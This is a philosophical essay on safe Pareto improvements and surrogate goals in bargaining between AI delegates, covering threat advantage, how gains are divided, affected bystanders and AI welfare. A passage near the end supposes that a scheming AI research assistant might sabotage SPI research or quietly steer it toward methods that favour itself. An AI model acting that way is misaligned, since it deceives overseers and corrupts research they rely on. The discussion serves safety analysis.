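The paper calls the right disagreement point debatable and says the constant matters little for studying the general pattern, which is its purpose. For the parties, though, the constant determines how much each one gives up. Whether to measure the target's gains from a world with the threat or from one without it is not a factual question, unlike how likely the threatener is to follow through.

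A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is measured against what would otherwise have happened, even if that includes a threat. A threatener who expects to extract something will refuse any arrangement that assumes it would have got nothing, so the predicted default is a sensible baseline for someone who needs both parties to agree, whether or not that baseline is just. The target may also agree, because a surrogate threat is better than a real one, and still deny that it has gained anything compared with being left alone.

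## Bargaining power and the division of the gains

A target that would have paid off a threatener pays the same amount after adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni counts this as an advantage of SPIs, because each party makes the same demands it would have made without one. Some philosophers would object that letting the stronger party keep its advantage means taking a position on who should get what. And when an SPI removes a disaster, the parties have to divide the resulting gain.

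### What stays the same when demands stay the same

In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over a successor's values. One demands half, and the other demands 80 per cent and backs its demand with a doomsday device. If both use renegotiation programs, their demands still clash, but they attempt a takeover without the device.

B keeps its leverage when it uses a renegotiation program. Suppose B meets a third system, C, whose original program would accept 20 per cent to avoid the device. If both use renegotiation programs, C still accepts 20 per cent, because renegotiation starts only when the original programs would have produced a wasteful result. B therefore still gets 80 per cent because of its device, even though B would not have used the device against C.

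When demands clash, though, the result depends on who is likely to win the takeover, and depends little on who demanded what. If A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, A gains far more from the new arrangement than B, even though B had the more frightening threat. A party's bargaining power includes both what it can get when the other side gives way and what it gets when neither does. Demand preservation, as DiGiovanni defines it, covers only what the parties ask for, so an SPI can meet that condition and still favour one side in every clash.

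### Refusing to give in

A commitment never to give in affects the threatener differently. *Surrogate goals and private information* also describes a simple threat game in which the target first decides whether to pay. If it refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or does nothing, in which case neither side loses anything. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than doing nothing, so a target that expects the threatener to think ahead will refuse. The threat works only if the threatener can convince the target that it would go through with it.

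Suppose the threatener can do this, and take the earlier figures: a payment of 40, and a threat that would cost the target 100 and the threatener 20. The target's payoff comes first:

| | Target would have paid | Target would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | −40, 40 | −100, −20 |
| **Surrogate goal** | −40, 40 | 0, −20 |
| **Target commits never to pay, threatener stays away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
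| **Target commits never to pay, threatener goes ahead anyway** | −100, −20 | −100, −20 |

The surrogate goal saves the target 100 in the right-hand column and doesn't change the threatener's payoffs. A successful commitment never to pay costs the threatener 40 in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column it saves the threatener 20, because the threatener no longer spends money on a threat that the target would have ignored. But if the commitment doesn't deter the threatener, a target that could have paid 40 loses 100. So the commitment isn't an SPI for either party.

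Many people would still prefer the commitment, at least if it were likely to work, because it stops extortion from paying.

### Threat advantage

R. B. Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) uses game theory to work out a fair division of evenings between two neighbours, Luke, who plays the piano, and Matthew, who plays the trumpet. They have only the same hour free for practice each evening, and each can hear the other through the wall. Each would most like to play alone. But Matthew would rather both of them played than neither, while Luke would rather neither did. Matthew can therefore credibly threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him about three evenings in five.

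John Rawls objects to Braithwaite's method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He changes the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing the violin. By Braithwaite's reasoning, Matthew may then play as often as he likes. Rawls concludes that the method lacks a morally acceptable starting point. He also considers trial by combat, which ranks claims by who wins. But he thinks people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning, so "to each according to his threat advantage" can't be one of those principles. A simulated war avoids bloodshed but still settles claims by who would win, so Rawls's objection would apply to it if anyone offered its result as just.

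In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier bases morality on a rational bargain and tries to correct its starting point by excluding anything the parties gained by making others worse off. In the threat game, the target would have had 0 if the threatener had left it alone, so it should start from 0 and owes no ransom.

In Gauthier's story, masters offer to put away their whips if their slaves will continue to serve them. Both sides would gain, because coercion burdens the masters and hurts the slaves. The offer closely resembles an SPI, since the service would continue without the violence. Gauthier argues that the slaves, once free, would have no reason to keep the bargain, because only coercion had made it attractive. This is a good argument about people who can walk away, but an AI delegate might be bound to comply. That would make the bargain stable, but it would also make the moral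 problem worse.

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) helps explain why people can disagree about whether such an arrangement benefits the weaker side. Nozick calls a proposal a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better off. But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient would prefer, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

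By the same test, if A was entitled not to face the device in the first place, B's demand for 80 per cent is still a threat after B agrees to give up the device. The agreement to fight without it is good for A, but it doesn't turn B's earlier demand into an offer.

Some leverage is easier to defend than an extortionist's. A union also gets more because it can harm the employer by striking, and a small country because it can inflict heavy losses on an invader. An SPI that preserved leverage only for those who deserved it would require someone to decide who did. Preserving everyone's leverage avoids that decision, but it also protects the extortionist.

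### Can someone correct the division later?

Defenders of SPIs can reply that they never called the division just. Braithwaite offered his three evenings in five as a fair division, whereas someone can recommend an SPI while calling its result unjust, because it is still better than a war with the same winner. Similarly, a ban on poison gas in war protects an aggressor's soldiers as well as its victim's, and few people take it as approval of the aggression.

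I find no fault with this reply as a defence of the theory, but it

 is less convincing as a defence of a particular choice. An outsider who could impose a fair settlement at no great cost, and arranges an SPI instead, has chosen to let the stronger side keep its advantage. An outsider who can only choose between an SPI and a war has not.

Another part of the reply is that someone else can correct the division afterwards. Suppose a court will later split the desert equally, giving each country 1, but only if neither has raised an army. The new instructions in the Demand Game are then no longer an SPI, because when only Aliceland would have demanded the desert, it would get 2 by default but 1 under the new instructions. A correction is therefore compatible with the SPI only if the parties would also face it after an armed contest.

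*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* acknowledges that a target with a surrogate goal still loses resources to extortion, and suggests combining surrogate goals with other measures against it. If the target becomes less willing to pay, it has to become equally less willing under surrogate and real threats, or the threatener will go back to real ones. A threatener who collects less than before is worse off, so the combination is not an SPI, even though the surrogate goal on its own may be. Reducing what the threatener collects may be a good reason to give up the guarantee that the threatener will be no worse off.

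Some divisions cannot be corrected later. A court can order a desert returned, but if A and B are deciding the values of a superintelligent successor, the successor may be more powerful than any court. In that case, the result's only merit may be that it is better than a war with the same winner.

### Choosing among SPIs

Even parties who accept the existing balance of power may disagree about how to share the gain from avoiding a disaster. The original Demand Game has only one SPI that changes anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer's variant, in which a clash can end with Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert, adds another. Aliceland prefers the new SPI, while Bobbesia prefers the original.

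If peaceful annexation is worth 2 to the country that gets the desert and 0 to the other, both countries prefer either SPI to war, which is worth −3 to each. They could also agree that Bobbesia gets the desert after a clash, or hold a lottery. If each country insists on a different SPI, they get the default and may still go to war.

However, the disagreement is smaller than the gain. Replacing war with annexation by Aliceland improves Aliceland's payoff by 5, and replacing it with annexation by Bobbesia still improves it by 3. Since only the war outcome changes, the SPI that Aliceland likes least gives it three-fifths of its best possible gain, regardless of how likely war was.

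The parties may not know which SPI they prefer. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine one SPI that mostly improves the war outcome and another that mostly improves the other three outcomes. To choose between them, a country needs to estimate how likely war is, and SPIs were supposed to make that kind of estimate unnecessary.

Kovařík's example of the selection problem is the Wingman Dilemma, in which two friends each want to be the cool guy for the evening:

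| | Wingman | Cool guy |
|---|---|---|
| **Wingman** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Cool guy** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both try to be the cool guy, both get 0. An SPI could replace that outcome with a lottery over who gets to be the cool guy, giving the friends expected payoffs that add up to 3. But they have to agree on the odds. Suppose each friend submits a program that demands a certain expected payoff and insists on being the cool guy if the two demands add up to more than 3. Any pair of demands that adds up to 3 is then an equilibrium, including 1.5 each, or 2.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. This is the Nash demand game, a standard model of bargaining in which two people each claim part of a total and get nothing if their claims exceed it.

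Here an even split is the obvious answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly suggest that players of a symmetric game might settle on a symmetric SPI. But many disputes aren't symmetric, and whether a dispute counts as symmetric can depend on facts that aren't in the payoff table, such as one side's longer history in the desert.

### Accepting the other side's choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can benefit without solving the selection problem by instructing its delegate to accept any SPI the other side names, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. In the Demand Game, a country that does this gets at least 0 after a clash instead of −3.

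The condition prevents the other side from naming a wasteful SPI, but not a lopsided one. If Bobbesia knows that Aliceland will accept anything efficient, Bobbesia can claim the desert after every clash. The more accommodating country then gets the smaller gain. If both countries are equally accommodating, neither names an SPI and they need a way to break the tie, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a lesser problem.

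A party can rationally accept a gain of 3 when the other side gets 5. But a developer who builds this policy into an AI system has decided that avoiding a failed agreement matters more than getting an equal share. That decision may be right when failure means war, but it is harder to justify when the default is only mildly wasteful.

### A minimum for each party

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a method that concedes less. It finds the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome. In their scheduling example, the efficient slots are worth 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, so this minimum is 1 for each player, compared with 0 if the meeting doesn't happen. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes this minimum as what a player would get from its least preferred trade.

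Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a failed negotiation. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an efficient point from the overlap. If they don't, the original result stands. Announcing a set is safer than proposing a single outcome, because the players don't have to guess the same compromise.

But adding an outcome to the set can leave the player who adds it worse off. Suppose Player 1 always includes the outcome in which both players get 1. This raises Player 1's payoff from 0 to 1 against a stubborn counterpart, but against a more generous one, the rule might pick that outcome when the players would otherwise have agreed on something better for Player 1. So Player 1's program looks at the other program first and adds the extra outcomes only where they improve on the result it would otherwise get.

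Player 1 also adds only outcomes that leave Player 2 with its minimum, or with what it would have got anyway if that is higher. Player 2 therefore has no reason to bargain harder to reach them. If both players reason this way, their sets overlap at a point that gives each at least its minimum. The proof assumes that each player is certain the other won't respond to these additions by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. The published algorithm also needs the repair that DiGiovanni's agenda describes.

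DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the method can't guarantee players much more than the minimum, even with many rounds of renegotiation that each improve on the last. For example, if each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the final round, each offers only a little at a time, and they run out of rounds with most of the gain unclaimed.

In the armed part of the Demand Game, the efficient outcomes are worth 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 to the two countries. Each country's minimum is 0, which is much better than the −3 from war. But the full game also includes outcomes in which an armed country invades an unarmed one, worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. These are efficient too, since the victim can't do better without the invader doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition covers all efficient outcomes, without first removing dominated actions, so each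 country's minimum in the full game is −5. That is worse than war, so the guarantee is worthless.

Excluding every outcome that requires a dominated action would solve the problem here, but it would also exclude mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone has to decide which outcomes to exclude. They might exclude the invasion of a defenceless country because they predict that no country would disarm alone, or because they make the moral judgement that nobody should have to accept such an invasion.

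Threats affect the minimum as well. In the threat game, the efficient outcomes are that the target pays 40 or that nothing happens. The target's minimum is therefore −40 and the threatener's is 0. When the target refuses and the threatener would have carried out the threat, the possible results are:

| | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | −100 | −20 |
| **Surrogate goal** | 0 | −20 |
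| **Renegotiation to the minimum** | −40 | 0 |

Both methods improve on the default, but the target prefers the surrogate goal and the threatener prefers renegotiation, so choosing a method also means choosing how to divide the gain.

### Rules for dividing the gain

The parties could instead agree on a general rule for choosing an SPI. Only some of these rules compare one party's gain with the other's. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia replace war with a lottery that gives Aliceland the desert with probability *p*. Compared with war, Aliceland gains 3 + 2*p* and Bobbesia gains 5 − 2*p*. The last column shows what happens if we multiply Bobbesia's payoffs by ten, which doesn't change what Bobbesia wants.

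| Rule | Original payoffs | Bobbesia's payoffs multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | Any lottery | Bobbesia gets the desert |
| Equal gains, or the largest possible smaller gain | Even odds | Aliceland gets the desert |
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | Even odds | Even odds |
| Equal shares of each party's best possible gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Even odds | Even odds |

Without a common scale, the results of the rules based on totals and equal gains depend on arbitrary units. The Nash rule doesn't need a common scale, because multiplying one party's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same lottery still has the largest product. For the same reason, the Nash rule still gives even odds here if the countries disagree about how likely war was.

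However, a rule can avoid interpersonal comparisons and still reward threat advantage. Suppose war were less bad for Aliceland, with a payoff of −1 instead of −3. Aliceland then gains only 1 + 2*p* from the lottery, and the product (1 + 2*p*)(5 − 2*p*) is largest when *p* = 1, so the Nash rule gives Aliceland the desert after every clash. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it a 62.5 per cent chance. Gauthier's bargaining rule is equivalent to Kalai–Smorodinsky for two parties, but he applies it only after removing the effects of coercion from the starting point.

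Neither rule includes a reason why the parties should adopt it. Aliceland will prefer the Nash rule here and Bobbesia will prefer Kalai–Smorodinsky, so they may end up bargaining over rules instead of SPIs.

### How much bargaining remains

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often this problem arises in their 350,000 random games. They treated the choice of an SPI as a bargaining problem in which the parties play the original game if they fail to agree. They valued each SPI for each player by that player's average gain, assuming all undominated outcomes are equally likely. A game counts as genuine bargaining if both players can gain but no single SPI is best for both. The last two columns cover only those games and show the share of their best possible gain that players get on average.

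| Method | Games with genuine bargaining | Both players prefer the same SPI, where both can gain | Share of best gain at the other player's favourite SPI | Share of best gain under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious payoffs | 0.2% | 97% | 46% | 82% |
| Fictitious payoffs with payments | 7.4% | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Token game | 3.2% | 61% | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with burning | 3.2% | 61% | 14% | 68% |
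| Token game with payments | 8.3% | 37% | 9% | 62% |

With fictitious payoffs, the players almost never have anything to disagree about, partly because the method offers few SPIs to choose from. Payments create more SPIs, but they also let one player take nearly all of the gain, which makes agreement harder.

The fourth column shows how a player fares when it accepts the other side's choice. In a token game, an accommodating player gets on average 15 per cent of what it could have gained, far less than the three-fifths in the Demand Game. War in the Demand Game is so bad that avoiding it matters more than who gets the desert. Payoffs in the random games are all drawn evenly from the same range, so few of these games have such a disastrous outcome. An accommodating player may therefore give up less of its possible gain in the conflicts that SPIs are mainly meant for.

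Sauerberg and Oesterheld got very similar results with three other bargaining rules, including one that maximizes the total gain and one that equalizes the players' gains. But they assume that each player knows how much every SPI is worth to the other. In practice, an SPI's worth to a player depends on that player's private beliefs about what would have happened by default, and players have reason to misrepresent those beliefs.

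When a token game with payments can help only one player, there is no division to negotiate, but the other player still has to consent and gains nothing by doing so. In the lopsided game of Chicken, only Player 1 can gain, and Player 1 can't share that gain without giving up the guarantee that neither player ends up worse off than by default. Player 1 gains nothing when only Player 1 dares, so paying Player 2 a fixed fee for agreeing would leave Player 1 worse off in that case. If Player 1 paid only in the other three cases, Player 2's incentives would change, and the two players might no longer play as they would have by default.

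## Whose interests are counted

An SPI's guarantee covers only the players in the payoff table, so whoever draws up the table decides whom the guarantee protects. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the desert in the Demand Game as "sparsely populated", so people live there, but their table lists payoffs only for the two countries. They describe an unarmed clash as harmless "for the original players".

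### The people in the desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer don't say how any outcome affects the inhabitants, so the third payoff in each cell below is invented. Suppose that the countries would fight a war mainly in each other's cities, which would keep oil companies out of the desert for years, but that after an unarmed clash the leaders would quarrel for a while and then drill the whole desert together, ruining the inhabitants' wells.

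| What the commissions would have done | Default (Aliceland, Bobbesia, inhabitants) | Under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3, −1 | 1, 1, −5 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0, −4 | 2, 0, −4 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2, −4 | 0, 2, −4 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

In the first row, each country gains 4 and the inhabitants lose 4. The new instructions are still an SPI for the two countries. The commissions have no reason to bargain differently, because the inhabitants have no moves.

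Other numbers would reverse the result. If the war passed through the desert and harmed the inhabitants by 10, the same instructions would leave them better off by 5. Bystanders probably gain from most SPIs that prevent wars, since wars kill many people who had no say in starting them, and a doomsday device would kill far more. But whether they gain depends on the particular war, and the proof doesn't guarantee it.

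The same paper describes a version of the SPI that would be better for the inhabitants. The commissions play with tokens, and if both tokens say "demand", the countries act as if both had refrained. Each country again gets 1, but the inhabitants get 0 instead of −5. Neither parliament would lose anything by choosing this version, but neither has a reason to choose it if the table lists only the two countries' payoffs.

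The seaway dispute in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows the same problem without any invented payoffs. By default, neither country claims waters that already belong to the other. In the token game, if both countries write "announcement", there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them takes the full seaway with its navy, including the other's established waters. Each country accepts this because it is as likely to win the seaway as to lose it. People who fish in those waters might see it differently, but they have no payoff in the table. Outsiders appear only through the "international outrage" that makes some claims unprofitable for the two countries.

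### Listing everyone affected

The obvious remedy is to add the inhabitants to the table, since the definition of an SPI works for any number of parties. With three parties, the original instructions don't meet the definition because of the first row, but the version with tokens does.

Compensation could also make the original instructions a Pareto improvement. If each country paid the inhabitants 2 after an unarmed clash, and everyone valued the payment equally, all three parties would end up with −1. That is better than war for both countries and no worse for the inhabitants. The commissions' scores would stay the same, so the payment wouldn't affect the bargaining. But the inhabitants would have to think the money made up for their wells, and under the Pareto standard that judgement is theirs.

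If the available changes stay the same, counting another party can only rule out SPIs, because a change must then also leave that party no worse off. Suppose each affected person has a 99 per cent chance of not being made worse off by a change, independently of everyone else. With 100 people, the chance that nobody is made worse off is about 37 per cent. With 1,000 people, it is about 1 in 23,000. In practice, people's outcomes are linked, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a change that affects a whole society will nearly always make somebody worse off.

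Some of the people who lose from an SPI have a weak claim to have their interests counted. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma included a jailer who wants the two prisoners to serve as much time as possible. No strict SPI would be left, because anything that helps one prisoner without hurting the other is bad for the jailer. Adding an arms dealer to the Demand Game would similarly rule out disarmament as an SPI.

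We could exclude the jailer and the dealer by counting only parties who have a choice to make in the game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* assumes, unless it states otherwise, that every player has at least two actions. This is a reasonable convention for a mathematical paper, but as a rule about whose interests matter, it would also exclude the inhabitants, and in general the people with the least power over what happens to them. Counting everyone with a stake would include the inhabitants, but also the jailer. To include the inhabitants without the jailer, we have to judge what they want or are entitled to. SPIs avoid such judgements between the listed parties, but someone may have to make them when deciding whom to list.

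The theory can accommodate any choice of whose interests to count, because Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 framework works with any ranking of outcomes. An adviser could require that neither the countries nor the inhabitants lose, while ignoring the dealer's interests.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw a related distinction between direct and social alignment of AI systems. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to others. Social alignment also takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects, to the extent that society considers this desirable. One of their examples is a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but increases political polarisation. An SPI between two operators likewise serves both their goals but can still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit expect that social alignment will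 generally require outside intervention, for example through laws or social norms. In the desert, that could mean a court that lets the inhabitants challenge the two parliaments' agreement.

### Outsiders who take part

An outsider who buys the countries' security, a contract that pays out when their token game ends badly, isn't protected from loss either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the purchase an ordinary bet. If the countries play the Demand Game's symmetric equilibrium, a buyer who pays 0.5 for the security has a 15/16 chance of losing it all and a 1/16 chance of gaining 7.5.

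Sauerberg and Oesterheld see no problem with this because outside parties have no inherent stake in the game and no control over it. That is convincing for a professional investor, who chooses the risk and can spread it over many bets. But the inhabitants do have a stake. They could buy the security as insurance, because if the countries drill the desert together instead of going to war, it pays out exactly when the drilling ruins the wells. They would then be paying the two countries for protection against harm the countries themselves cause.

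*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a different scheme from game theory that also protects only those who take part. Players can let a mediator choose their actions, and the mediator is designed to make those who delegate better off without leaving any of them worse off. With two players, delegating is never worse than playing for oneself, whatever the other player does, but in some games with three or more, staying out is never worse than delegating. In simulations with learning agents, the mediator raised total welfare above that of the original games. This is encouraging for people outside such agreements too, although a higher total doesn't rule out losses for some of them.

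Surrogate goals can also change who gets threatened. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives also want her to live. If they all adopt unrelated surrogate goals, a threat to create Alice's platinum sphere puts pressure only on Alice, while a death threat still puts pressure on the whole family. An extortionist may therefore go back to death threats. But if people with partly different concerns share a surrogate goal, some may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have been aimed mostly at others. He adds that an agent might choose an unusual surrogate goal to attract fewer threats. He proposes solving these problems with a mapping that gives similar original goals similar surrogates, but he doesn't know how separate agents could agree on one.

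### Principals with bad aims

An SPI must leave every party in the payoff table at least as well off as it would have been by default, whatever that party wants. When two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor, this requirement applies even if one of them is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It also applies to an extortionist, who keeps whatever leverage the threat provided.

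Vojtěch Kovařík considers the objection that SPIs might empower bad actors, for example by helping companies avoid costly competition such as price cuts. He thinks this possibility should make us wary, but replies that the concern isn't new and applies to research on cooperation between AI systems in general.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper can describe two shops that each choose whether to keep prices high or cut them. If both cut, each earns 2, and if both keep prices high, each earns 3. If only one cuts, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Cutting is the better move whatever the other shop does, so by default both cut. Instructing both shops' delegates to keep prices high is a strict SPI, but it is also a price-fixing cartel. If the shops' costs don't change, their customers pay at least 2 more in total for the same goods. Kovařík points out that competition law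 in most countries would forbid this, and that conflict between companies often makes a market work for its customers. Ending other kinds of business conflict, such as attack advertising, might harm no one.

His reply shows that SPIs aren't uniquely dangerous, but they could help companies collude where an ordinary agreement would fail. Companies can fix prices by an ordinary agreement only if they can settle on its terms, and two companies that each expect to win a price war may be unable to. An SPI would let them avoid the cost of the price war even if they still disagree about who would win it.

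Kovařík also asks whether SPIs could help with bad threats without disrupting good ones. His examples of good threats include taxes, the police and telling a child that there will be no ice cream if the toys stay on the floor. If a surrogate goal works as intended, the person threatened is as likely to comply as before, so a good threat remains as effective. But the punishment's other effects are lost. If a burglar dreads a harmless ritual as much as prison, either might deter them equally well, but the ritual wouldn't prevent an undeterred burglar from breaking into more houses. The police might therefore refuse the substitution, or the burglar's neighbours might want them to.

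Some SPIs help a bad actor more than others. An exact surrogate goal leaves the threatener's payoffs unchanged and gives the whole improvement to the target. An agreement like the one in the Demand Game improves the outcome of a clash for both sides, so an aggressor ends up stronger than it would have after a war. Someone who fears what the aggressor will do next has a reason to prefer surrogate goals, or to refuse the agreement and accept the risk of war.

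DiGiovanni finds one advantage in giving misaligned systems equal standing. The agenda proposes to have AI assistants do much of the research on SPIs. A scheming assistant, one that secretly works against its overseers, might sabotage research that threatens its plans. But DiGiovanni writes that a misaligned AI has no clear incentive to sabotage SPI research, because SPIs are designed to make all parties better off. The agenda still includes a commitment to watch for sabotage.

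The caution is justified. Kovařík's bandits do better by adopting the SPI once they are on the road, but they would have done better still if nobody had heard of SPIs. A misaligned system that expected to be in the bandits' position would have a reason to hold back the research. A system that welcomed SPIs could still try to influence which ones the researchers develop, because different SPIs divide the gains differently. An assistant could do that without sabotaging anything by working hardest on the methods that favour it.

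### The welfare of the delegates

The table doesn't list delegates as parties either. After an unarmed clash, the parliaments pay Alice and Bob as if there had been a war. Both countries are fine, but the commissions lose their fees. This seems fair enough if Alice and Bob knew the terms and could have turned the job down. Delegates risk more in single combat, since the champions take on the armies' danger.

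A surrogate goal puts an AI delegate in a similar position. It makes the delegate, in DiGiovanni's words, "terminally disprefer" the surrogate outcome, which means disliking it for its own sake. If a surrogate threat is carried out, the principal is spared, but the delegate gets an outcome it strongly wanted to avoid. This may be bad for the delegate if it has welfare.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, robustly agentic or both in the near future, and so have interests that matter morally. If only conscious experience matters, carrying out a threat against a surrogate goal harms the agent only if the agent feels something like distress. If having and pursuing its own goals is enough, frustrating an important goal may harm the agent even if it feels nothing.

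Research on AI welfare doesn't seem to have addressed surrogate goals yet. The nearest discussion is in *A framework for assessing AI welfare risk*, which considers an AI system at risk when more capable agents can obstruct its preferences. According to the framework, flexible preferences lower this risk, while competition and conflict between systems raise it. A surrogate goal is risky by these standards. Other agents must be able to frustrate it easily, or they would have no reason to threaten it instead of the system's original goals. It also has to be inflexible, because an agent that could drop the goal when threatened would no longer respond to the threat.

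Whether the surrogate goal makes the agent worse off also depends on the default. Suppose the business owner's competitor threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements, the agent refuses to give in, and the competitor carries out the threat. The figures below are invented and assume that the agent cares about the owner's reputation as much as the owner does.

| Who handles the threat | Harm to the owner | Harm to the agent |
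|---|---|---|
| The owner, without an agent | 10 | No agent exists |
| An agent without a surrogate goal | 10 | 10 |
| An agent with a surrogate goal | 0 | 10 |

Compared with the second row, the surrogate goal spares the owner and leaves the agent no worse off, but compared with the first, it moves the harm from the owner to the agent. So the objection that surrogate goals only shift harm onto the agent is fair when the owner would otherwise have handled the threat alone, but much weaker when an AI agent with similar concerns would have been there anyway.

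Even then, the harm could grow if threateners carried out their threats more often. An owner who knows that refusing a threat will at worst distress the agent has little reason to avoid confrontations, and may choose a more stubborn agent. DiGiovanni's variant, in which the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal, also makes each carried-out threat slightly worse for the agent. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal of preventing something that would be very good by the original standards, so that carrying out the threat would be beneficial, but an agent with welfare would still suffer from it.

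There may be ways to avoid the problem. DiGiovanni notes that an agent needn't change its preferences broadly, as long as it concedes to surrogate threats as often as to ordinary ones. An agent that only followed this policy might not dislike the threatened outcome at all. It is unclear whether a system could be trained to act as if it cared without making it care. The countries could also use tokens, which give the delegates no new goal. Simulated war looks equally harmless, unless the simulation is so detailed that it contains soldiers with welfare of their own. That possibility is remote, but the war would then have victims, which simulating it was meant to avoid.

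### Why people promote SPIs

Much of the early work came from people who want to reduce suffering. According to Gloor's *Our Mission*, the Foundational Research Institute, where Oesterheld began working on the topic, researched how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. It later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, which says it aims to reduce the worst risks of astronomical suffering, or "s-risks", and lists conflict between AI systems among its research programmes. Baumann's post presents surrogate goals as a way to reduce s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* page also prioritises avoiding astronomical suffering, and recommends cooperation partly because escalating conflicts could plausibly lead to the worst outcomes.

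This doesn't count against the theorems, whose validity doesn't depend on what their authors hoped for. The research also isn't the project of a single movement. The US National Science Foundation supported Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, and the Center on Long-Term Risk paid for the study in which Kovařík set out his objections.

The motive helps explain why the promoters want a tool that works for principals of every kind. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, aligning AI systems with human intent appears to be neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. Someone who believes this will want conflicts to do less damage even when none of the systems involved has good values. The Red Cross is neutral between armies for a comparable reason. It couldn't otherwise reach the wounded on both sides, and helping them is not a value-neutral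 aim.

The Pareto standard can also conflict with that purpose. Suppose two AI systems would by default destroy each other, and an SPI lets both survive. If both then create vast numbers of suffering minds, the SPI has made both systems better off, but someone who wanted as little suffering as possible would have preferred their mutual destruction. Anyone who promotes SPIs as a way to reduce suffering must therefore believe that conflict between such systems usually leads to more suffering than their survival would.

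Baumann argues that threats differ from most disasters because someone designs them to be as bad as possible by the target's standards. Threatening to kill people may be the most effective way to pressure an AI system that has learned to care about what humans want. Preventing threateners from carrying out such threats could therefore remove some of the worst outcomes, even if it also preserves some bad actors. This argument relies on an uncertain prediction about what powerful AI systems would do, and people who share the aim of reducing suffering could still reject it. DiGiovanni also warns that attempts to stop AI systems from ruling out SPIs might have large harmful side effects, so the agenda focuses on narrow reasoning failures instead of trying to change how the systems bargain.

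### Who gains when conflict becomes cheaper

The parties with the most to gain are those for whom conflict is far worse than giving in. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* uses mutually assured destruction as its example. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, then under its stated conditions the paper's method ensures that annihilation won't happen. Nearly everyone outside the dispute also benefits from that.

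In less extreme conflicts, the gains go to parties that stand firm. The SPI in the Demand Game adds 4 to each country's payoff when both demand, and nothing otherwise. If the commissions choose independently and demand with probabilities *a* and *b*, each country's average gain is 4*ab*. A country that always demands gains an average of 2 per dispute against neighbours who demand half the time. One that demands a quarter of the time gains 0.5, and one that always yields gains nothing, because it would never have gone to war.

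Surrogate goals also favour targets that resist threats, since threats are never carried out against a target that always gives in. If other parties become bolder because clashes have become safe, targets that always give in will face more demands than before.

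## Giving an AI system a surrogate goal

How often an agent gives in to threats affects who gains from its surrogate goal, so anyone who builds such an agent influences how the gains are divided, even if they leave that tendency unchanged. The builder must also choose an outcome for the agent to want to avoid and decide how large a threat of that outcome should count as equal to a given real threat. The definition of an SPI doesn't determine any of these choices.

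### Choosing a harmless outcome

The threatener should lose something if the outcome happens, but the principal should not. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* adds that the outcome should be rare, so that the agent doesn't waste effort preventing it in everyday life, and that it should be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice tried to protect her life by adopting the goal of preventing murder in general, a death threat would threaten both goals. The agent should also mind some versions of the outcome more than others. If Alice only minds whether a platinum sphere exists, an extortionist who wants to make a stronger threat has to threaten her life as well. If she minds large spheres more than small ones, the extortionist can threaten to create a larger sphere instead.

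An outcome that is harmless to the principal may still hurt other people. Baumann suggests that anger at the burning of flags or holy books might be a kind of existing surrogate goal, standing in for the success of a country or religion, though he calls this debatable. Suppose a company gave its agent an aversion to holy books being burned. If someone threatened to burn them and did, the company would lose nothing, but believers would be outraged. Burning banknotes is a better choice, partly because few people have reason to object to it.

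Baumann also considers a dormant surrogate goal, which makes Alice mind only those spheres that someone creates to carry out a threat. An agent with this goal has to tell threats from ordinary trade, which he thinks is quite difficult. Two scenarios from Oesterheld and colleagues' experiments show why. In one, an airline will cancel a route unless the airport cuts its landing fees by $30,000. In the other, an employee will join a competitor unless the employer grants a raise. Both count as threats in the experiments, but many people would call them bargaining.

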